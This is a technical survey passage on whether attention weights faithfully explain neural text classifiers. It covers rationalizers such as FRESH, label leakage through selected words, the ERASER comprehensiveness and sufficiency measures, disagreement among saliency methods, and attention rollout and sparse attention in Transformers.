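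1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score the words.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring span of a fixed length, and discard the rest of each text.
3. Train a new BERT classifier from these excerpts alone.

The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful, because the second classifier can use only the words it receives, even if attention explains the first classifier poorly. The next table gives F1 scores for predictions from the full text and from rationales, using the best variant of each method. The task in Evidence Inference is to identify what a medical abstract reports about a treatment, and the task in MultiRC is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true.

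| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

On long texts, FRESH comes within a few points of the full-text classifier. Its nine-point loss on SST is unsurprising, since 20 per cent of an average 17-word sentence is about three words. FRESH therefore loses more accuracy on short texts than sparse attention does, but its guarantee applies to words rather than hidden states.

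Recent work still treats this guarantee as the main advantage. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls it "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the selected words as responsible for the classification. Both descriptions are true of the predictor but too strong for the whole system, because the selector takes the full text as input.

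### When the choice of words gives away the label

A selector and a predictor that train together can settle on a code, the same risk that Treviso and Martins saw in their trained explainer. Suppose the selector passes on the first word of a review to signal "negative" and the last word to signal "positive". It passes on "not" from "not good" and "bad" from "not bad", and the predictor gets both right. The rationale for the positive prediction is then "bad", which is exactly what the predictor saw but doesn't tell the reader why the review is positive.

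Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations in a second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. To look for these explanations, they trained a separate network to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDB, where chance is 50 per cent, it guessed correctly 69 per cent of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54 per cent for FRESH. On AG News, where chance is 25 per cent, the figures were 41 and 35 per cent.

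FRESH probably leaks less on these datasets because its selector and predictor are trained separately, so training doesn't reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of words. But the selector still depends on a classifier that processes the full text. On Evidence Inference, the positions of the words FRESH selected predicted the label better than those from Lei and colleagues' model (39 per cent against 33, with chance at 33).

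These figures do not establish that the predictors used the positions. Reviewers may put praise and criticism in different places, in which case the positions of honestly selected words would also reveal something about the sentiment. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their experiment does not prove that the predictors used the positions, and conclude only that the method does not rule it out.

A selector can also mislead without any visible code. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector might base its decision on "Iran" but send the predictor "disappointed", because it has learned which words people usually mark. If it does this consistently, the predictor will learn to give the answer the selector already reached. The rationale looks sensible, and a test of the positions might not detect the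 problem.

Such failures, which the literature on rationalizers calls degeneration, recur in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a selector that chose the first sentence for one class and any later sentence for the other. The researchers then discarded models whose selections for the two classes fell in different parts of the document. This catches codes based on position but not codes based on particular words or punctuation marks. Larger networks do not solve the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found that rationalizers built on pretrained models often selected many meaningless tokens.

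### Attempts to stop the leak

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a third network that predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out, and trains the selector to make this network fail. If the selector passed on only "a" from "what a dull film", the third network could use "dull" to predict the label. This discourages the selector from using uninformative words as a code for the label, but it also pushes the selector to pass on all the evidence, which may not fit in a short rationale when a long review repeats its complaint many times.

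*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the order of training. Its method, REAL-X, first trains the predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input, and only then trains the selector to choose which parts to pass on. Because the predictor is trained first, it cannot learn a code based on the selector's choices. But it must handle every possible subset of the input, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional word.

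*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows how a code can arise from the values that replace unselected inputs. In its example, a network predicts a café's profit from the temperature and the sales of various drinks. Profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate below 20 degrees, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above 20 degrees. A selector trained to pick few inputs can drop the temperature on every warm day and replace it with zero, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The explanation then omits the temperature on all warm days, even though it matters every day.

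Their remedy is to replace a dropped value with a random one from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily tell that anything is missing. Each input x_j has a mask value m_j between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

where x̂_j is the random replacement. Selector and predictor can then train together with ordinary gradients. In principle, the replacements should fit the inputs that remain, but such values are hard to generate, so Ellinson and colleagues draw each one independently. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated inputs.

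Those experiments used tables of numbers, images of digits and genetic data. Text may be harder, because words depend heavily on their neighbours. Replacing two words of "what a dull film" with random ones could give "what seven dull under", and a predictor could learn to detect the replacements. The mask also weakens the guarantee that inputs are excluded, because an input with a mask value of 0.1 still partly reaches the predictor.

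None of these methods explains how the selector reached its choice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this for FRESH and say it is also unclear how the predictor uses the words it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a model first decides from the full text and a highlight is then chosen and checked as evidence for that decision. This keeps the original model's accuracy and prevents the selector from making a hidden decision of its own. But it gives up the exclusion guarantee, because the predictor has read every word, including the "not" before "good".

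## Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Nobody can directly observe which words a model relied on, so the tests use rank correlations and erasure counts as proxies. If a proxy is poor, faithful attention can fail the test and unfaithful attention can pass it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many researchers now use two measures from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. To test a rationale, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, delete it from the text, and separately delete everything else. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class when it reads the full text x. For the same class, p(r) is the probability from the rationale r alone, and p(x∖r) is the probability from the remaining words. Then

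comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence without the rationale. A low score is better for sufficiency, because it means the rationale alone keeps the model confident. DeYoung and colleagues score a heatmap by taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn as the rationale and averaging the results.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "dull, boring, overlong" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The other probabilities in the table are also invented.

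| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability from the other words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| overlong | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| dull, boring | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Either "dull" or "boring" is almost enough to determine the prediction, so deleting one changes little while the other remains. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "overlong" first, and the attention weights of a classifier that attends mostly to "dull" and "boring" would correlate negatively with the leave-one-out scores. In a case like this, the low correlation reflects a limitation of leave-one-out. Comprehensiveness has the same limitation for one-word rationales, where it equals leave-one-out apart from the sign.

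The two measures also rank "dull" and "overlong" in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input i a score φ_i. It changes the inputs by random amounts I_i and checks how well the scores predict the change in the model's output s:

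infidelity = average of (Σ_i φ_i I_i − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

ERASER's own results also show a reversal. The next table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for classifiers that combine BERT, an LSTM and an attention layer. LIME repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a source supports a claim, and e-SNLI is SNLI with human rationales.

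| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

Gradients have better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention has better sufficiency on five of them, usually by a small margin. On FEVER, attention barely differs from random words on either measure. LIME does best in every row, but it has an advantage because its scores come from the same kind of deletion that the test uses.

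DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and present both measures as a starting point. Later papers use the same names but sometimes define them differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the predicted class changes, so every rationale for "dull, boring, overlong" would have a comprehensiveness of zero. In its version, a higher sufficiency score is better. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the usual formula for sufficiency but swaps the two measures when it describes them in words. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the formulas.

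### Texts unlike any in training

Both measures depend on how a model responds to texts with words removed. A classifier trained only on complete reviews may react to "dull … the … of" in ways unrelated to how it classifies complete reviews. The usual objection, which goes back to Hooker and colleagues, is that confidence may drop because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing.

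Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. For any one trained model, they point out, removing the words clearly caused the drop. But the size of the drop depends on things the model did not learn from data.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure the importance of "dull", one replaces it with a placeholder token and compares the two outputs. But the model never saw a lone placeholder during this training, so its output for one depends largely on its random starting parameters and other settings. Two training runs could produce models with the same output for every word in the dictionary but different importance scores for "dull". People expect an importance score to reflect what the model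 learned about the word, but much of this score reflects those starting parameters and settings instead.

The method of removal matters too. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, in five ways, including cutting the words out, replacing them with a placeholder and setting their embedding vectors to zero. When the same words were removed from SST inputs, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with placeholders.

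One remedy is to add a shortened copy of each text to the training data, which keeps the label and a random 5 to 50 per cent of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. It also eliminated most of the difference between the methods of removing words.

It also changed the faithfulness scores. The table shows the best scores, in percentage points, that a random search found for BERT models. The search tries many random sets of words for each text and keeps the best set.

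| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with shortened texts | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with shortened texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | −17.05 | −12.69 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | −7.42 | −5.97 |

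Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores, because it is easier to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the model has not been trained on such inputs. The scores may instead have fallen because a model trained on fragments learns to use all the evidence in a text, so no small set of words is indispensable. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because training on fragments produces a different model from the one under study.

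The negative sufficiency scores mean that the models were more confident when given part of a text than when given all of it. If a random search can find such parts, a good sufficiency score is weak evidence that the model used a particular rationale.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited the gap by combining a classifier with a detector that recognises shortened texts and changes the output only for those. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and highlighted words for complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the unaltered classifier.

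The result means that a high score is poor evidence of faithfulness when it comes from a developer with a reason to want one. It does not mean that published scores are wrong by this much, because no ordinary classifier contains such a detector. Hsia and colleagues also obtained the best possible scores on EVAL-X using rationales that merely encode the label, which Jethani and colleagues had designed the measure to catch.

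The older tests have less of this problem. Leave-one-out turns "what a dull film" into "what a film", which could occur in a real review, whereas ERASER's measures delete up to 99 per cent of a text. But deleting one word at a time leaves in place any other words that carry the same information. Deleting more words at once can reveal this redundancy, but it makes the text less natural.

### Saliency instead of attention

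Some researchers think people in this dispute have expected too much of attention. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe that most of the papers look for the words that matter most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, exist for this purpose. Bastings and Filippova write that "there are no compelling reasons to use attention" for this goal and this user.

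Bastings and Filippova mainly argue that saliency methods usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. This is how attention could miss the "not" in "not good" while leave-one-out ranked it first. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, researchers might as well use them directly, which takes one backward pass through the network. They note that even in translation, Ding and colleagues found that saliency aligned words better than attention did.

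A model's sensitivity to a word is different from the word's contribution to the output. The gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the word's embedding vector estimates the contribution, but this estimate fails when the model is very confident. Suppose the output is σ(x) and x = 6. The gradient is 0.0025, so gradient times input is 0.015, but raising x from 0 to 6 raises the output by 0.498.

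Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient over m steps between an uninformative input b, such as all zeros, and the actual input e:

score of word i = (e_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f/∂e_i, with the gradient taken at b + (k/m)(e − b)

With enough steps, this gives 0.498 in the example. The scores of all the words then add up to the difference between the outputs for e and b. Some researchers test faithfulness by checking this sum, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with this property pass the test trivially.

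Many of the doubts about attention also apply to saliency. Bastings and Filippova list several themselves: deletion produces unfamiliar inputs, some saliency methods have proved unreliable, and a list of separate word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". Such a list can rank "not" first without showing that it reverses "good". Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods on images, randomising the network's weights in one check and using random labels in another. According to Chaszczewicz, only two of the methods passed both checks. She adds that failing a check does not make a method unreliable in general, since the network's structure and the task can also make the saliency maps look alike.

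The argument against attention is still convincing for a developer who wants to rank the input words. It is less helpful for choosing a replacement, and Bastings and Filippova decline to endorse a particular saliency method. The choice of method matters a great deal if the methods rank the words differently.

### How far importance measures disagree

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five such methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using an LSTM classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, two variants of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Kendall's tau averaged 0.27 between methods, leaving out pairs of methods that are similar by design, and 0.17 between these methods and attention. On average, then, two methods put about 63 per cent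 of word pairs in the same order, and a method and attention about 59 per cent.

The averages hide a large difference between the models. In each cell of the next table, the LSTM's value comes first and DistilBERT's second.

| Pair of rankings | IMDB | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.15 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
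| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.87 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.10 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.22 |

On SST, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rank the words almost identically for the LSTM but produce nearly unrelated rankings for DistilBERT. Across all five datasets, the measures agree slightly better with the combined attention weights from all of DistilBERT's layers (0.17) than with one another (0.11).

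Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by whether different methods agree. If faithful methods had to agree, at most one of these methods could be close to the truth about DistilBERT. They think it more likely that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings can be equally faithful. For instance, when two words contradict each other, there may be no right answer about which is more important.

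This weakens any argument that attention is unfaithful because it correlates poorly with one importance measure. It does not refute Jain and Wallace's argument, which rested on comparing correlations. For LSTMs on film reviews, the importance measures agree with one another far better than with attention, as Jain and Wallace had found for gradients and leave-one-out. LIME and integrated gradients work quite differently, so a shared design cannot easily explain their agreement. The gap is absent on SNLI in both studies, and for DistilBERT in Neely and colleagues' results. The case from low correlation is therefore good for the models and texts that started the dispute but poor for others.

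Neely and colleagues cite Meister and colleagues' study of sparse attention as an example of the practice they criticise. The falling correlation which that study reported on IMDB already had a problem with ties. Neely and colleagues' objection applies equally to results that favour a method, such as the higher correlation with gradients that Mohankumar and colleagues reported for their Diversity LSTM.

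*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also found that explanation methods disagreed on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and suggested that the disagreement may grow as models become more complex. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) concerns a similar conflict between leave-one-out and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

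The choice of statistic can also change how faithful attention appears. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2021) compared attention weights with saliency scores in an image network and found a Kendall's tau of about 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7 for most images. Cosine similarity is high whenever two sets of positive numbers are fairly even, whatever their order. For example, the weights (0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23) and the same four in reverse order have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a tau of −1.

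### Tasks with a known answer

One way around the problem is to build a task in which the part of the input responsible for the label is known in advance. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) does this with mosaics of nine segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label. The other eight come from the same background distribution whatever the label. The training data contain the labels but not the position of the foreground.

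The model's focus network scores each segment separately, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Its classification network then predicts the label from the weighted average of the segments. In the basic version, the average uses the raw segments, so no encoder can move information between positions before the averaging. Pandey and colleagues measure how often the foreground segment gets the highest score, referred to here as correct focus.

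Using small artificial datasets, they found three ways for an accurate model to focus on the wrong segment. In one, the focus network learned to score the foreground above the background for two of three classes but below it for the third. Mosaics of the third class therefore produced an average that looked like background, which the classification network learned to classify as that class. The model classified every mosaic correctly but focused on the correct segment in only about 67 per cent of them.

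In another dataset, a focus network restricted to linear functions could not separate foreground from background at all. The classification network compensated for the focus network's mistakes, and accuracy was again 100 per cent, while the focus was correct about 67 per cent of the time. The remaining failure occurs when the classification network is powerful enough to recognise the label from a plain average of the segments, because it can then learn the task before the focus network learns anything useful.

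These models show that training for accuracy alone does not guarantee attention to the responsible segment, even without a mixing encoder. It is harder to say whether the attention is unfaithful, because the known answer identifies what determined the label, which is not always what produced the prediction. In the first example, the model treats the missing class as the default, so replacing a foreground segment of that class with another background segment would probably leave the prediction unchanged.

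Pandey and colleagues then tried several methods meant to make attention sparser. Their larger experiment used small photographs as segments, with cars, planes and birds as the foreground classes. The model averaged either the raw images or the outputs of the focus network's sixth layer. The table gives accuracy and correct focus as percentages, with the average number of weights above 0.01 in brackets.

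| Weighting method | Raw images: accuracy | Raw images: focus | Sixth layer: accuracy | Sixth layer: focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 (4.2) | 95.12 | 86.21 (4.7) |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.76 | 79.97 (3.5) | 95.39 | 83.64 (3.6) |
| Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 (1.9) | 94.23 | 85.54 (2.5) |
| Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 (2.6) | 95.07 | 91.34 (4.8) |
| Hard attention | 92.13 | 87.63 (1.3) | 74.45 | 86.50 (1.5) |

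With raw images, sparsemax improved correct focus by almost 12 points without loss of accuracy. This is some of the best direct evidence that sparsemax can make attention point to the right part of an input. But the gain did not recur when the model averaged the sixth layer, where sparsemax was 0.7 points behind softmax. Nor did it recur on a dataset of artificial data points, where sparsemax was 0.7 points behind in one version of the model and 0.2 ahead in another.

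Sparsity does not seem to explain the gain either. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser but did not improve focus. Spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squares, had the best focus in the sixth-layer version, although its weights were no sparser than softmax's. Hard attention uses a single segment for each prediction. On the artificial points it chose the right segment only 12 per cent of the time, although its predictions were 97 per cent accurate. The photograph results are averages over two or three training runs, so small differences mean little.

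Pandey and colleagues also tested an image-captioning model's attention against boxes people drew around objects. When the model produced a word for an object, the 20 most attended of 196 image patches had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the object's box, compared with 0.24 for 20 random patches. As with translation, attention was informative when an output word corresponded to something in the input.

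Unlike these mosaics, a review is made of words that depend on one another, and the evidence for its label may lie in many places. Chaszczewicz cautions that a method that recovers the known answer on a constructed dataset may not do so on real data.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

Tests of faithfulness can disagree on real texts, so someone has to choose among them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no measure is correct in itself, because requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately leaves several choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. How the explanation will be used can settle some of these choices.

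When American lenders turn someone down for credit, they must send a notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons. They found that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others unresolved.

In the review "dull, boring, overlong", the word "dull" is enough on its own for a negative prediction, which is what sufficiency tests. The prediction would also survive without "dull", which is what comprehensiveness tests. A heatmap that shades "dull" darkly is therefore right if it is read as showing which words are enough for the prediction, but misleading if it is read as showing which words the prediction needs. A study that calls attention faithful or unfaithful should state which of the two it tested.

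Current practice rarely goes that far. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to examine how removing attention layers from large language models affects explanations by LIME and a version of SHAP. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also uses both measures, in Hase and colleagues' formulation. *Explanation Bias is a Product* notes that researchers have seldom checked how the two measures behave when a model performs poorly. It tests them on models that should have no reason to associate any word or position with a class. If an explanation of such a model still favours certain words, a good measure should expose it.

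## Sparse attention in Transformers and large language models

A Transformer has many sets of attention weights, unlike the classifiers at the centre of the dispute, which have one. The 12-layer version of BERT has 12 heads in each layer, so it computes 144 × 122 × 122 weights, or more than two million, for a text of 122 tokens. Anyone who wants a heatmap has to select a few of these weights or combine them, and different choices give different heatmaps.

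In the classifier, a weight of zero keeps a hidden state out of the prediction, but in a Transformer it only keeps one token's vector out of one head's average at one position. The same information can still reach that position through another head, or through a third position one layer later. Each layer also adds its result to the vector it started from (a residual connection), so a token's own vector reaches the next layer even if every head gives it zero weight.

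Attention can be sparse in every head of a Transformer without giving a short rationale. If each position combines its own information with that of only three others in every layer, then after four layers a vector can depend on up to 4⁴ = 256 positions, more than the 179 words of an average IMDB review.

### Large weights on short vectors

An attention head transforms the tokens' vectors before it averages them. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

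y_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, x_j is the vector at position j, and training sets W_V, b_V and W_O. The output is a sum of the vectors a_ij f(x_j), so Kobayashi and colleagues measure each position's contribution by the length of its vector in this sum:

‖a_ij f(x_j)‖ = a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

In the BERT head where the vector lengths ‖f(x)‖ varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the shortest vector would need about 13 times the attention weight of the longest to contribute as much.

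Clark and colleagues found that many heads in BERT give very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Yet changing these weights had little effect on BERT's predictions of masked words. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the text contains nothing for it to collect. Softmax helps to explain this, because its weights have to sum to 1 and the head cannot simply give every token a small weight.

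The vector lengths support this suggestion. Across all of BERT's heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The large weights fall on short vectors, so the separator contributes little.

An attention sink is a position that collects attention weight without carrying content. In GPT-2, an early language model that reads text from left to right, the sink is the token that marks the beginning of the text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that this token's share of the attention rises after the early layers and stays high in the later ones.

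Sparsemax and entmax weights also sum to 1, so sparse heads still need a sink. A head with no relevant tokens to attend to could put all its weight on the separator, which would then appear in the heatmap as the only reason for the output.

In BERT, rarer words also tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). A heatmap of the weights would therefore not show that BERT discounts common words. In German–English translation, Kobayashi and colleagues extracted more accurate word alignments from the contributions than from the weights alone.

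However, the measure ignores a vector's direction. In "what a dull film", the contribution of "film" has length 0.21 × √5 = 0.47, the second largest after 1.83 for "dull", even though "film" adds nothing to the prediction.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure describes what happens within a layer, where the vectors already mix several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace the weights back through all the layers, called attention rollout. Let A_l be the table of weights in layer l, averaged over its heads, and I the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Then

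Â_l = ½A_l + ½I

R_l = Â_l R_(l−1), starting from R_1 = Â_1

Each row of R_l divides one position's vector after layer l among the input tokens.

Suppose a two-layer model processes "not good". In the first layer, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, "good" attends only to itself, so a heatmap of that layer shows no attention from "good" to "not". Including the residual connection changes the first-layer weights to 0.4 for "not" and 0.6 for "good", and leaves the second-layer weights at 0 and 1. The rollout for "good" therefore includes "not", with a weight of 0.4, and gives "good" the remaining 0.6.

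The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route from a token to a position, then adds up the results for all the routes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out this sum for two layers and three tokens. Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, so that a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. It is much slower than rollout because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length instead of the square.

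They tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. One of their importance measures, blank-out, replaces each token in turn with a placeholder and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings on a scale from −1 to 1 but cannot be compared directly with Kendall's tau.

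| Method | Blank-out, first layer | Blank-out, last layer | Gradient, first layer | Gradient, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout agrees with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But for this task, the raw weights of the first layer do almost as well on both measures without rollout's matrix products.

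The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappeared on a DistilBERT model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark that identifies the relevant tokens independently of the network.

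Rollout also uses only the weights, so an attention sink can score highly even if its vector is short. Abnar and Zuidema warn that their method makes many simplifying assumptions and would be biased on models that generate text from left to right. In such models, which include most current language models, later positions can attend to early tokens but not the other way round, so attention accumulates at the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema say the weights would have to be adjusted for this before rollout is used.

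### Similar attention, opposite outcomes

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 28 layers, on 2,500 prompts. Each prompt has an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and includes an instruction not to use that word. On 624 prompts, the model's most likely answer contained the word anyway.

The model fails more often when the forbidden word is a very likely answer, so Rana compared prompts where, without the ban, the model would have given that word with a probability of at least 0.8. Attention was almost the same in the 438 failures and 465 successes. On average over heads and layers, the mention of the forbidden word received 1.1 per cent of the attention in failures and 1.2 per cent in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both.

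The layers' outputs did differ between successes and failures. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's score by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, raised the score by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Much of the difference therefore arose outside attention, so an attention heatmap could not show it.

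The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of the cases where it used the word and 93 per cent of the cases where it avoided it. This attention pattern is therefore not a good explanation of the failures, although it would have looked like one if only failures had been examined. The first version of the paper did not include the comparison with successes.

The result concerns one model with ordinary softmax attention, and averages could hide a few heads that behave differently in the two groups. Attention could still affect whether the model obeys, since heads with similar weights can pass on different vectors.

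Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, examined how individual items contributed to the results of five models for different tasks, such as finding passages that support an answer and predicting the next event in a sequence. For each example, they took the five items with the highest attention, removed the contributions of every possible subset, and calculated each item's average effect on the model's performance. The rank correlation between this effect and attention ranged from −0.08 to 0.09. In 44 to 54 per cent of examples, depending on the task, the most-attended item made the result worse.

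This is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it seems, because Yu and Ha measure the effect against the correct answer. A passage that pushes a model strongly towards a wrong answer has a negative effect, but a faithful heatmap should still highlight it. Their result shows attention does not identify helpful items. To test whether it identifies influential ones, they would have to ignore the sign of the effect or measure the change in the model's own prediction.

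Yu and Ha propose multiplying each item's contribution by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1. They tested this in a model that selects evidence for answers, where irrelevant sentences received slightly more attention than the real evidence without the gates. The gates averaged 0.89 for real evidence and about 0.5 for irrelevant sentences, but ranking quality rose only from 0.911 to 0.914 out of 1, less than the variation between random seeds. The gates slightly worsened results on some other tasks. Since a gate never reaches zero, it does not produce a rationale either.

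### Heads that learn how sparse to be

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replaced softmax with entmax in every head of a translation model. Each head has its own α, which training adjusts between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). This requires the derivative of the weights with respect to α. For α above 1 and a word with non-zero weight, it is

∂a_i/∂α = (a_i − ã_i)/(α − 1)² + (η_i − ã_i Σ_j η_j)/(α − 1)

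where ã_i = a_i^(2 − α)/Σ_j a_j^(2 − α), with the sum over the support, and η_i = −a_i ln a_i. In "dull, slow film overall", raising α from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the weight of "dull" from 0.56 to 0.58 and reduces that of "film" from 0.09 to 0.06. A word that already has zero weight stays at zero.

On four language pairs, the adaptive model scored 0.1 to 0.9 BLEU points higher than the softmax model, but trained at 75 per cent of its speed. At first, α fell in most heads. After about a thousand training steps, some heads became sparser, including one in which α had fallen to about 1.3 before ending near 2. In the encoder, the final values of α formed two groups, one close to 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5. Many heads stayed fully dense, and Correia and colleagues suggest that an entirely sparse Transformer may perform worse than one with both sparse and dense heads.

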